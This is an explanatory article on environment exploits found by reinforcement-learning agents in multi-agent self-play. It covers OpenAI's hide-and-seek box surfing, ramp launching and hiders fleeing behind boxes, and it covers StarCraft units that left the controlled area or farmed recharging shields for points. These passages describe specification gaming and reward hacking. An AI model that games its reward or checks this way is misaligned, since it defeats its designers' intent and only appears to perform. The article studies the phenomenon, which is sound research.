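# Environment exploits discovered by agents in multi-agent self-play

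## What self-play is and what it means to exploit an environment

Self-play means training a program to play a game by having it play copies of itself or other programs that are learning at the same time. It has produced strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and some video games (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*).

Many of these games run in simulations, which have flaws. The physics is approximate, the map may have edges that nobody checked, and the software linking the program to the game can behave in ways its developers did not foresee. Programs trained by self-play sometimes win by using such flaws. The best-known cases come from a simulated game of hide-and-seek that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues built at the AI company OpenAI. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes how the seekers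 learned to ride on boxes to reach the hiders' shelter.

### Learning from reward

These programs learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score for how well it did, and adjusts itself so that the actions that preceded high scores become more likely.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) simulated sumo matches between two robot bodies in a round ring. They used MuJoCo, a simulator that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. The simulator, the ring and the rules of the match make up the environment. The agent is the learning program that controls one of the wrestlers, either a humanoid with 17 powered joints or a four-legged "ant" with eight.

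At every step the agent receives an observation. In sumo this includes the angles and speeds of its own joints, the forces pressing on its body, the opponent's position and joint angles, the distance to the edge of the ring and the time left. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs an action, which in sumo is a setting for each powered joint. The simulator applies both wrestlers' actions, calculates where everything is a moment later, and sends back new observations. One full match is an episode. When it ends, the winner receives a reward of +1000 and the loser −1000. After each large batch of experience, the learning algorithm (Proximal Policy Optimization, which Baker's team also used for hide-and-seek) changes the network slightly so that actions with better results than expected become more likely.

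What training tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with distant rewards counting for less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard formula:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Bansal and colleagues set γ to 0.995, so a win 100 steps away is worth about 606 points now and a win 200 steps away about 367. The sum depends only on the rewards and when they arrive, so an elegant throw and an ugly shove give the same return if they end the match at the same moment.

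A humanoid that cannot yet stand will almost never win a match, so a reward for winning gives it nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added small rewards at every step, which in sumo were for staying upright and close to the centre of the ring. They phased these out over roughly the first 10 to 15 percent of training, after which they rewarded only the result of the match.

### Opponents that learn

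The sumo agent also needs an opponent. It would learn little from one far above its level, which would win whatever the agent tried, or from one far below, which would always lose. A copy of the agent is always about as good as the agent itself. This is the main attraction of self-play, and it is why researchers often say that self-play supplies its own curriculum.

In the narrow sense, the opponent in self-play is a present or past copy of the learner. In practice, researchers also use the term when separate networks learn together. In a penalty shoot-out built by Bansal and colleagues, for example, the kicker and the goalkeeper had separate networks because their jobs differ, and both learned together.

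Much of the theory concerns zero-sum games, in which the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Sumo is close to zero-sum. The winner receives +1000 and the loser −1000, but in a draw each wrestler receives −1000, the same as for a loss. The payoffs then add up to −2000, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

Which copy the agent faces matters a good deal. The simplest method always uses the latest one. Zhang and colleagues note that this works when skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where skill isn't transitive, an agent that trains only against its latest self can go from rock to paper to scissors and back, beating its predecessor each time without getting better overall. The usual remedy is to keep old copies and draw opponents from them.

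Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents against opponents drawn from different stretches of the training history, then matched the agents against one another. Humanoids trained only against the latest opponent won 25 percent of their matches on average, while those trained against opponents from the more recent half of the history won 63 percent. For ants, drawing on the whole history worked best, with a win rate of 50 percent compared with 34 percent for training against only the latest opponent. The researchers suspect that early humanoids are useless as opponents because they fall over within a few steps, while even an untrained ant offers some opposition in a small ring.

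Self-play can also train a population of policies that start from different random settings and play against each other's present and past versions. This is meant to stop an agent from specialising too closely in one rival's habits. Bansal and colleagues found that humanoids trained in a population of three did significantly better than humanoids trained alone, but using a population made little difference for ants.

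### How one player's tactic becomes the other's task

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), at the AI company DeepMind, named this process an "autocurriculum" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They begin with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which people have played for millennia, so nearly all of the difficulty comes from the opponent.

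An autocurriculum, in their definition, is a self-generated sequence of challenges that arises when learners adapt to one another. A challenge here means a change in how well one policy does compared with the alternatives. In sumo such a sequence might run as follows:

1. Both agents have learned to stay on their feet. Standing firm is a decent policy, because neither wrestler can do much to the other.
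2. One agent learns to charge. Standing firm now loses matches, so the other agent has a new problem, although the rules and the reward are the same as before.
3. The other agent learns to step out of the way at the edge of the ring. Charging has become risky.
4. The first agent now has to learn to charge without overshooting, or to wait, and whatever it settles on will be the next problem for its rival.

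The charge and the sidestep both appeared in one of Bansal and colleagues' training runs. The opening stalemate and the reply to the sidestep are added here to complete the pattern.

A reinforcement learning agent normally has to balance using what already works against trying something new. In an autocurriculum, an agent can keep doing what seems best and still end up in unfamiliar situations, because its opponent has changed and the policy that used to be best no longer is. Leibo and colleagues call this effect "exploration by exploitation".

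Self-play does not guarantee progress. Leibo and colleagues point out that a game structured like rock-paper-scissors can produce an endless series of challenges that only repeats the same few. Forgetting can cause similar repetition, because an abandoned tactic can work again if an agent loses the ability to beat its earlier versions. This is another reason to keep old copies in the pool of opponents.

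### The scoring rule, the environment and the opponent

Agents can also win in ways their designers don't want. The general term for this is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, an agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the specification, and they treat the exploitation of simulator bugs as its own class of specification gaming.

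An agent that competes with others can exploit three targets. A Markov game, the mathematical model behind multi-agent training, represents each one separately. The first is the reward function, which turns events into points. The second is the transition function, which takes the current state of the world and every agent's actions and gives the next state. The third is the opponent's policy. An agent can benefit wherever any of these differs from what the designers expected.

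An agent exploits the scoring rule when it collects points for something other than the intended achievement. Sumo agents that kept receiving the small rewards throughout training learned only to stand up and move to the centre of the ring, and they lost heavily to agents that had trained mainly on winning. An agent exploits the environment when it achieves the stated goal by a route that should not exist. In small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, learning agents ran their units out of the area the training software controlled, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. An agent exploits the opponent when it wins only because of a weakness in a particular rival's policy. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained a humanoid that stopped a runner from reaching the finish line in 86 percent of matches without ever standing up, because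 its posture on the ground led the runner's network to choose bad actions.

The learning algorithm treats exploiting the opponent and exploiting the environment as the same thing. Gleave and colleagues show this by fixing the opponent's policy and folding it into the transition function, which leaves an ordinary single-player problem with the opponent as part of the environment. The two kinds of exploit differ when the opponent is replaced. An opponent exploit stops working if the new opponent lacks the old weakness. A flaw in the simulator is still there in the next match, though an opponent may learn to block access to it.

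The StarCraft case comes from Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems. They sort such cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent does something that is valid under the scoring rules but misses their purpose. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. They distinguish the groups by the repair needed, which is generally a new reward for the first and a change to the environment for the second.

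This test is useful, but its result depends heavily on which fix the engineers choose. In StarCraft, they changed the logic at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the engineers had instead deducted points for leaving the area, the same behaviour would have gone into the other group. They call the line between the groups "necessarily fuzzy", which seems right, since the reward and the environment jointly define the task. Neither group is specifically about opponents.

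*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter account, but only of the scoring rule. It compares the reward an agent trains on, the proxy, with the true reward its designers care about. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The paper shows that this condition is very demanding. Over all possible policies, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet it only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives every outcome the same score. Some gap between the proxy and the designers' purpose is therefore to be expected in almost any task. But the account fits the StarCraft units poorly, because it compares two reward functions and the units' designers did want them to win. Adding "and do not leave the area" to the true reward would make the case fit, but this approach would require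 listing every flaw in the environment before anyone had found it.

An environment exploit is behaviour that earns the stated reward through a feature of the simulator, map or interface that the designers did not intend agents to use. Suppose the sumo simulator handled contact at the rim of the ring badly, so that a wrestler with one foot wedged there became impossible to push over. An agent that discovered this would win real matches and collect the same +1000 as an agent that had learned to sidestep. The training process would be identical in both cases, and the wedged foot would count as an exploit only because the designers did not intend it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes such behaviour, from the agent's point of view, as "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

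It is hard to define exploits by designers' intentions, because designers seldom write them all down. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the false assumptions behind these failures are mostly details the designer never thought of, so "did not intend" has to cover what nobody considered as well as what somebody meant to rule out. They also place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from brilliant to degenerate, and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. Designers can also be ambivalent about a single behaviour. Baker and colleagues present riding on boxes as one of the six stages of strategy their agents went through, but near the end of the paper they list it among the unwanted behaviours that better environments should prevent.

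## How the hide-and-seek game works and its six stages of play

Riding on boxes was the fifth of the six stages. The seekers began doing it only after the hiders had countered all their simpler strategies, so the exploit is hard to understand without knowing the rest of the game.

### Rules and scoring

Baker and colleagues' game runs in MuJoCo, the simulator also used for the sumo matches. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps, and some immovable walls and rooms. The numbers of players and boxes and the layout of the walls change from game to game, so a team cannot just memorise a good hiding place.

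Agents can move, grab objects and lock objects in place, and they can combine these actions in a single step. They move by pushing themselves in any direction along the floor or by turning. When they grab, they take hold of the nearest object, which then moves with them until they let go. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so seekers cannot move a box that the hiders have locked. Grabbing and locking work only on objects that are close by and in front of the agent.

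Each agent observes the positions and speeds of objects and other agents only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks its view. A sensor also measures the distance to whatever surrounds the agent.

An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 40 percent, or 96 steps, are a preparation phase in which the game holds the seekers still and nobody scores. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if the whole team is out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see even one of them. The seekers receive the opposite. If the hiders stay hidden for h of the 144 steps, each hider's total for the episode, without discounting, is

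h − (144 − h) = 2h − 144

The hiders' total score ranges from −144, when a seeker always has at least one of them in view, to +144, when the seekers never see anyone. Suppose a fort keeps the hiders out of sight until step 200, when a seeker climbs in and watches them until the end. The hiders were hidden for 104 rewarded steps and visible for 40, so they finish with +64 and the seekers with −64. Seekers therefore gain much less by breaking into a fort late than by breaking in early. The whole hider team loses points even if only one hider is visible.

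Agents also lose points for straying too far outside the play area, which can push a score below −144. This penalty followed trouble with the first builds of the game, which had no boundary, according to Dharna and colleagues. The rest of the reward depends only on who can see whom. Agents earn nothing for touching a box, climbing a ramp or building a shelter, so they learned to use these objects because doing so helped them hide or seek.

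### How the agents learned

Baker and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization to train a single set of network parameters for all hiders and seekers, so this was self-play in the narrow sense. Each agent still acted only on its own observations, which included its team, and its own memory of the episode. When the researchers gave the agents separate parameters, all six stages still appeared, but training took more games.

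The number of boxes varies, so the network can't use a fixed list of inputs. OpenAI's web post on the project, *Emergent tool use*, describes a network that represents each object separately, then combines these representations using attention, which weighs the relevance of each item in a set. The order of the objects makes no difference.

Training also used a second network, the value function, which estimates how many points an agent can still expect from the current situation. The algorithm compares the result of each action with this estimate. The value function receives the full state of the game, including objects and agents the acting agent cannot see. The acting agent never receives this information, and the value function is not needed after training.

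A seeker outside a closed fort can't tell whether the hiders are inside it or behind a wall on the far side of the arena. A value function limited to the same view would give poor estimates, and the algorithm would have trouble distinguishing good moves from lucky ones. When Baker and colleagues restricted the value function to what the agent itself could observe, training never got past the third stage. Without the extra information, which is available only during training, the best-known environment exploit in the field would probably not have appeared in these experiments.

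### The six stages

Baker and colleagues give episode counts for the stages up to box surfing. The count for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

| Stage | Team that gained | Episodes played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Both | From the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers | About 100 million |
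| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders | About 458 million |

These figures are rough. Quanta Magazine, for example, puts the start of box surfing at almost 390 million episodes. New tactics spread gradually, so any exact starting point is partly a matter of judgement.

At first the agents moved clumsily. Then the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run. A hider loses a point at every step in which a seeker can see it, at any distance, so running was a weak defence and the hiders needed something to block the seekers' view.

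The hiders learned to build a closed shelter during the preparation phase by pushing boxes together, or against existing walls, and locking them. The boxes were too high to climb and the seekers could not unlock them, so chasing was now useless. A seeker could run around the shelter for 144 steps and lose a point at every step.

The forts had no roofs, and after another 75 million episodes the seekers learned to push a ramp up to a fort, climb it and jump in. The hiders then had to deal with the ramps as well as the boxes before the seekers were free to move.

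The hiders managed this within about 10 million episodes, much faster than the seekers had learned to use the ramps. Before building, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there. Quanta Magazine also shows games in which they took the ramps into the fort. They probably adapted quickly because they already knew how to drag and lock things and only had to apply this to a new kind of object.

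Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since it appeared to take away the only tool the seekers had. None of the first four stages had surprised them. They kept training, and some 270 million episodes later the seekers started bringing a box to a locked ramp, which they could not move but could still climb. They then stepped from the ramp onto the box and rode it to the fort. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected this, and OpenAI says it did not know its "environment supported" some of the six strategies.

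Once the seekers could surf on boxes, any unlocked box was a threat, even one the hiders had no use for. In the sixth stage, the hiders learned to lock every box before the seekers could move. A lone hider with nine boxes and two ramps to secure has fewer than nine preparation steps per object, and it must also build a shelter. Locking the boxes kept the seekers from exploiting the flaw that makes surfing possible, which the hiders had no means of fixing.

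The fifth stage took much longer than the others, probably in part because surfing helps a seeker only if it completes a whole chain of actions. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies this difficulty in a much simpler game. One player must win n rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row to score, and any loss or draw ends the game. If both sides play at random, the chance of a reward is 1 in 3ⁿ, or 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds. The number of games needed for learning grows at the same rate, but it grows only in proportion to n if training can start from the last round and work backwards.

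Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method that restarts games from positions the agents have already visited. It favours positions where the estimated value is changing quickly or where the two sides' estimates disagree. They tried it on a simpler version of hide-and-seek with a single room in one corner of the arena, where play has four stages, ending with ramp defence. Their method reached all four with half as many samples as ordinary self-play. In the fort-building stage, it gave high priority to positions with a hider already next to a box, from which the useful next action is easy to reach. This supports the idea that agents spend much of the waiting time in hide-and-seek reaching the right positions by chance. We can't tell from this result how much of the 270 million episodes that accounts for, because box surfing was not among the four stages.

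The counts also depend on what the agents have learned before play starts. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, the players are foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. They see the arena as rendered images, and after each round they use a "playbook" to record what went wrong for the next round's agents. Shelter building and ramp use appeared within a handful of games. The agents of 2019 needed roughly 25 million and 100 million episodes for the same two tactics, but they began with random parameters, while a foundation model has already learned something about what ramps are for. The large numbers in the table therefore mostly measure how much play it takes to learn the tactics from scratch, and are a poor guide to how hard the tactics are for an agent that starts with some knowledge of the world.

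### Why the reward curve is not enough

In most reinforcement learning experiments, a rising reward means that the agent is getting better. In hide-and-seek, one team's reward is the negative of the other's, apart from the out-of-bounds penalty, so the reward curve shows only which team is ahead and by how much. OpenAI notes that reward alone cannot distinguish teams that are improving at the same pace from teams that have stopped improving, since the curve is flat in both cases.

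The plot published by Baker and colleagues shows average rewards on a scale from roughly −50 to 50, well inside the possible range. A hider score of +50 means the hiders stayed hidden for 97 of 144 steps, and −50 means 47. Quite different play can produce the same reward. Hiders could reach 97 hidden steps by locking away the ramps from seekers who know no other way in, or by locking every box against seekers who can surf on boxes.

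A new tactic can also start out too rare to stand out in the average score. Suppose seekers surf in one game out of ten, and surfing gives them 40 extra steps with a hider in view. Each of those steps changes the hiders' score from +1 to −1, so the hiders lose 80 points in that game and 8 points per game on average. On the published scale this is a modest dip, which could also occur if seekers had become slightly better at chasing.

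Rating systems such as Elo, which is used to rank chess players by their results against one another, can show that today's agents beat last month's, but not whether they won with a new strategy or by executing an old one better.

Baker and colleagues therefore recorded the largest distance that any box and any ramp moved, and how many boxes and ramps were locked at the end, for both the whole episode and the preparation phase. The preparation figures are especially useful because the seekers cannot move during that phase, so the hiders must have caused any change. When the hiders learn to build forts, they move and lock many more boxes in this phase. Ramp defence should likewise increase the number of ramps locked before the seekers start, and surf defence should increase the number of boxes locked.

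The seekers' tactics are harder to identify from such figures. If a box travels a long way after step 96, a seeker might have been riding it or dragging it along the floor. OpenAI acknowledges a similar weakness, that total movement does not show direction, and expects good statistics to become difficult and expensive to design as environments grow. Someone also has to choose the statistics in advance, and nobody would think to count the steps an agent spends riding on a box before knowing that agents can do so. Someone has to watch the games to discover a tactic like this one.

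As a more general measure, the researchers proposed a set of separate tests, including building a shelter and locking boxes in a required order. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each test and compared them with agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tests, but not by much. They could place boxes precisely in their own game but had trouble using that skill elsewhere without a lot more practice. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills were entangled with the game in which they had learned them.

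## Box surfing, ramp launching and leaving the play area

Hide-and-seek agents exploited their environment in at least four ways. Seekers surfed on boxes and used ramps to launch themselves into the air, while hiders got ramps out of the play area or ran away permanently behind a box. OpenAI described these behaviours in a web post, remarking that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. Packt Hub, a technology news site, relayed a short description of each. Only box surfing has a detailed published explanation, so any account of how the ramp exploits worked is partly inference.

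### Riding a box

A person standing on a crate cannot move it by pulling on it, because their feet push it back as hard as their hands pull it forward. To move it, they would have to push against something else, such as the floor or a wall.

Baker and colleagues modelled each hide-and-seek agent as a sphere. The agent's movement action applies a force directly to the sphere along two horizontal axes, with no equal and opposite force on anything else. Unlike a person walking, the agent does not need to push against a surface to move, so the force works just as well when the agent is in the air or on top of a box.

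Surfing also depends on how agents grab objects. When an agent grabs a box, the simulator keeps the distance and angle between them fixed until the agent lets go. Agents can grab only objects that are close by and in front of them, but this evidently includes a box they are standing on.

Suppose the agent has mass m and the box has mass M. The agent pushes itself with force F, and friction with the floor resists with force f. Once F is large enough to overcome the friction, the two accelerate as a single body:

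a = (F − f) / (m + M)

For the person on the crate, the pull and the push cancel, so F is zero and the crate stays where it is. In the simulator, the motion of an agent riding a box follows almost the same equation as that of an agent dragging one along the floor, with only small differences in friction. A seeker that can already drag boxes can therefore surf without learning a new way of moving, once it gets on top of a box.

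Getting on top is the difficult part. The movement force is purely horizontal, so agents cannot lift themselves and need a ramp to reach the top of a box. Baker and colleagues illustrate the whole manoeuvre with a game in which a lone hider locked both ramps and shut itself in a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker then did the following:

1. It grabbed a loose square box and dragged it next to one of the locked ramps.
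2. It went up the ramp and jumped onto the box.
3. It grabbed the box beneath it and pushed itself towards the fort, taking the box along.
4. At the edge of the fort, it jumped inside.

As Quanta Magazine points out, surfing gives seekers height as well as mobility. They can see over walls as they move, so a seeker may start scoring before it enters the fort.

The hiders' defence of locking every box was only partly successful. Their average reward kept falling after they discovered it, which Baker and colleagues attributed to teams of one or two hiders often running out of time. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Those are small gains for doubling or tripling the number of hiders, though a team that has locked every box cannot lock any more.

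Sources disagree somewhat about which flaw allows box surfing. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator, although the explanation they quote from the hide-and-seek researchers concerns how agents propel themselves. In their paper, Baker and colleagues also trace surfing to the movement action, and they list it separately from other unwanted behaviours in which agents exploited "inaccuracies of the physics simulations".

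Baker and colleagues' account seems right. MuJoCo correctly calculated what happens when an outside force acts on one of two bodies that are welded together, and a perfect simulator would have produced the same motion. To prevent surfing, the designers would have had to change the rules of movement rather than MuJoCo. They could have let agents push themselves only while touching the floor or a ramp, so that they could still climb. Or they could have applied an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent was standing on, as happens in reality.

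### Ramps and soft contacts

The ramp exploits probably do depend on the simulator's physics, and in particular on how it handles contact between solid objects.

A simulator calculates positions at separate moments, so a fast-moving body can already be partly inside another one when the simulator first registers that they have met. At 5 metres per second, with a calculation every hundredth of a second, a body moves 5 centimetres between one calculation and the next. MuJoCo does not forbid such overlaps. It treats contacts as soft, which means that bodies can sink into each other slightly and the simulator then pushes them apart, much as a spring with a shock absorber would:

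a = −kr − bv

Here r is the depth of the overlap, v is the speed at which it is growing, and a is the resulting acceleration, which is negative when it acts to reduce the overlap. The constant k sets the stiffness of the spring, and b sets the strength of the damping. If k were 2,500 per second squared and two bodies overlapped by a steady 2 centimetres, the simulator would push them apart at 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration due to gravity.

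In an ordinary collision, the damping absorbs most of the energy and the bodies settle with little bounce. Problems are more likely when something keeps forcing the bodies together. Hide-and-seek agents can easily do this because they can push at every step and have no reason to stop if pushing increases their reward.

Packt Hub reports that hiders "abuse contact physics" to remove ramps from the play area, but does not explain how. A plausible explanation, for arenas with an outer wall, is that a hider keeps pushing a ramp against the wall. The wall cannot move, so the ramp sinks into it slightly. If the ramp sinks in far enough, the shortest way to end the overlap may be through the far side of the wall, and the simulator then corrects the overlap by pushing the ramp out of the arena.

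Removing a ramp is a better defence than locking it, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp. If both ramps are gone, seekers can't climb directly into a fort or start surfing. Hiders would then have only two objects to deal with before the seekers could move, instead of as many as eleven. The penalty for leaving the play area might also help the hiders, because a seeker that went far enough outside to fetch a ramp would lose points.

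In Baker and colleagues' quadrant environment, a version of the game with a single room in one corner, agents lose points for leaving the play area or taking an object out of it. The paper does not link this rule to the ramp exploit, but the penalty would discourage hiders from removing ramps. Agents also cannot lock ramps in this version. The hiders learned to pull the ramp into the room and then block the doorways with boxes.

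Packt Hub reports that seekers learned their own ramp exploit, running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle to launch themselves upward. This would let a seeker get over a wall when it could not climb in. If the hiders locked the ramps far from any wall, launching should have been harder because the seekers could no longer set up the angle.

Since agents can only push themselves horizontally, the upward motion must come from contact with something. The slope of the ramp may simply have turned the seeker's forward speed into upward speed. Without friction, an agent moving at speed v could rise by at most v²/2g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, or about 1.3 metres at 5 metres per second. Alternatively, the seeker may have jammed the ramp against the wall, so that the ramp overlapped with the wall, the agent or both. The simulator corrects overlaps by pushing at right angles to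 the surfaces in contact, and on a sloping surface part of that push is upward.

The second explanation would account for why the wall and the angle mattered, although the wall may just have been the obstacle the seeker was trying to get over. OpenAI lists the launch among unintended exploits, which fits either explanation, since a jump can surprise designers even if the physics is accurate. The description of the seekers' exploit does not mention contact physics, unlike the description of the hiders' exploit.

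The movement action may also have made launching more useful, because agents can push themselves in mid-air and a launched seeker could presumably steer towards the fort. If so, the design choice that allowed box surfing also contributed to this exploit, whatever caused the initial lift.

### Running away behind a box

In the fourth exploit, which needs no unusual physics, a hider grabs a box, leaves the arena and keeps running while the box blocks the seekers' view.

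The preparation phase gives the hider a large advantage. Suppose it starts next to a seeker and runs in a straight line at speed u for all 240 steps, covering a distance of 240u. The seeker can move for only 144 steps, so at speed v it covers 144v. To draw level by the end of the game, it needs

v ≥ (240 / 144)u ≈ 1.67u

If the weight of its box slowed a hider to 60 percent of the seeker's speed, the seeker would therefore catch the hider only on the last step, if at all. But the seekers might not need to catch it, since they could also try to see around the side of the box, which is harder from further away.

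Running away works less well for larger teams, because a hider that has escaped gains nothing while a teammate is still visible. Either the whole team has to flee or those left behind have to stay hidden.

Accounts differ on how common the exploit was. Dharna and colleagues say the hiders always won in the early builds without a boundary. Packt Hub says hiders learned to run endlessly only in rare cases when there was no explicit penalty for leaving. The two may be describing different stages of development, as the researchers changed the game repeatedly before the published version.

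Baker and colleagues set the penalty for leaving at −10 for any agent that goes outside an 18-metre square. The paper does not specify whether an agent receives this penalty once or at every step it spends outside. The difference determines whether running away still pays, as the undiscounted totals for a lone hider show:

| What the hider does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Flees and stays hidden, with no penalty | +144 |
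| Flees and stays hidden, paying once | +134 |
| Stays inside and is hidden for 97 of the 144 steps | +50 |
| Stays inside and is always visible | −144 |
| Flees and stays hidden, paying at each of the 144 steps | −1,296 |

A one-time penalty would hardly matter. A hider inside the arena would have to stay hidden for 139 of the 144 steps to do as well as one that fled, and the hiders' published average reward never gets far above 50. If the rule that nobody scores during the preparation phase also covers the penalty, a hider could avoid it entirely by leaving before the seekers started to move.

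If the penalty applies at every step, a hidden hider outside the square receives +1 − 10 = −9 per step, which is worse than the −1 it would receive in full view inside. Leaving briefly could still raise the hider's total reward if it improved the rest of the game. Turning a visible step into a hidden one is worth 2 points, so each step outside would have to turn more than five visible steps into hidden ones. Even an exit that changed all 144 steps from visible to hidden would gain only 288 points, enough to offset the penalty for 28 steps outside.

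The −10 penalty for leaving the play area probably applies at every step. Baker and colleagues describe it in the same terms as the per-step rewards for hiding and seeking, and a one-time penalty would have done little to keep the agents inside. At −10 per step, a hider that left and never returned would do worse than any hider that stayed inside.

However, the penalty does not stop hiders from using a box as a shield inside the permitted area, and in some versions of the game they did so.

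### What walls change

Baker and colleagues trained agents on seven versions of hide-and-seek to test how much variety between games mattered. They kept the batch size (the amount of experience used for each network update) constant. In the table, "varied" means a feature changed from game to game.

| Hiders and seekers per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
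|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | Varied | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | Varied | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Varied | Varied | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | None | 2, with boxes as shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Varied | None | 2, with boxes as shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomising the environment helps agents discover new strategies, even though the agents must then cope with a wider range of games. Their results show that walls matter, since agents reached all six stages in every version with walls and in no version without them. With walls present, reducing each team to one agent and fixing the number and shape of the boxes did not change the number of stages.

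Removing the walls reduces variety and also takes away building material. In the games that Baker and colleagues illustrate, hiders closed one fort with two boxes and a wall, and another with three boxes. A lone hider has 96 steps to fetch everything, and without walls it may be easier to grab one box and keep it between itself and the seeker. Larger teams can share the building work, which would explain why teams of one to three still reached four stages without walls.

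None of the seven versions has fixed walls, so comparing them cannot separate the benefit of having walls from the benefit of varying them. In the quadrant environment, the interior walls are fixed and only the doorways move, yet agents still progressed as far as ramp defence. This suggests that the first four stages do not require varied walls. It is weaker evidence about box surfing, because the quadrant environment also differs from the main game in its boxes and locking rules.

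A simpler environment does not necessarily have fewer unwanted behaviours. In environments without walls, agents did not progress to box surfing, but in two of the versions the hiders ran away behind movable shields instead. Baker and colleagues describe this strategy as less sophisticated, but it had the advantage of needing only one box and no fort.

Agents could find something the designers had overlooked even in an arena with walls all around and a penalty for going near them. In the food protection variant, Baker and colleagues put three hiders, two seekers and seven long boxes in a walled arena with 50 pieces of food. The seekers received +3 for each piece they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. After a 100-step preparation phase, hiders also lost a point for getting too close to the wall, a penalty meant to keep them near the food. The researchers expected the hiders to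 build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

The hiders learned to build a small fort around the seekers. The game prevented the seekers from moving themselves during the preparation phase, but other agents could still push them. After about 70 billion training samples, two hiders had learned to push the seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance, ready to bring a box once the others were out of the way. They then closed off the corner, sometimes with a second box to make sure the seekers could not escape. Baker and colleagues had not expected this. The simulator's physics was working normally, and the hiders did not need to leave the arena.

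## Environment exploits in other competitive simulations

Stories about programs that win a game by breaking it mostly circulate informally, and many have no known witness. Three of the better ones, about StarCraft II, tic-tac-toe and a space-combat wargame, can be traced to a named participant or event. None of the programs learned by self-play in the narrow sense, although the wargame program came close.

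### StarCraft units that left the battlefield

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small StarCraft II battles that test how well agents learn to work as a team. A separate agent controls each unit in one army and sees only that unit's immediate surroundings. It can move north, south, east or west, attack an enemy within range, or stop. The game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, commands the other army. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the learning team.

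Researchers can use the default reward, which is based on damage, kills and victory, or an alternative that gives only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The default reward also had a loophole, as Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues. Some enemy units have shields that recharge, and damage to shields earned points. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing it earns 150 points for damage plus a bonus for the kill, but only once. Stripping its shield and letting it recharge earns 50 points each time, for as long as the battle lasts. The agents learned to do this instead of finishing off their enemies.

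Agents cannot collect extra points in this way when only the result counts. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without the additional rewards, the team saw rewards going up and thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control". The software then handed the units back to StarCraft II's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent".

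A team that loses every battle has an average reward of −1. If the built-in AI is equally good with either army, it should win about half of the evenly matched battles, which would raise the average to about 0. The agents only had to keep walking to get this improvement, whereas winning by fighting would have required them to learn tactics such as concentrating their fire on one enemy without wasting shots on a unit that was already dying.

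However, leaving was probably far from the best policy. QMIX, the strongest learning algorithm that Samvelyan and colleagues tested, won more than 95 percent of its battles in each of the five easiest scenarios. One of these pits three Stalkers and five Zealots against an identical team, and the built-in AI could hardly win 95 percent of even battles against itself. The exploit may therefore have held the agents back, since a team that always leaves gets little practice at fighting.

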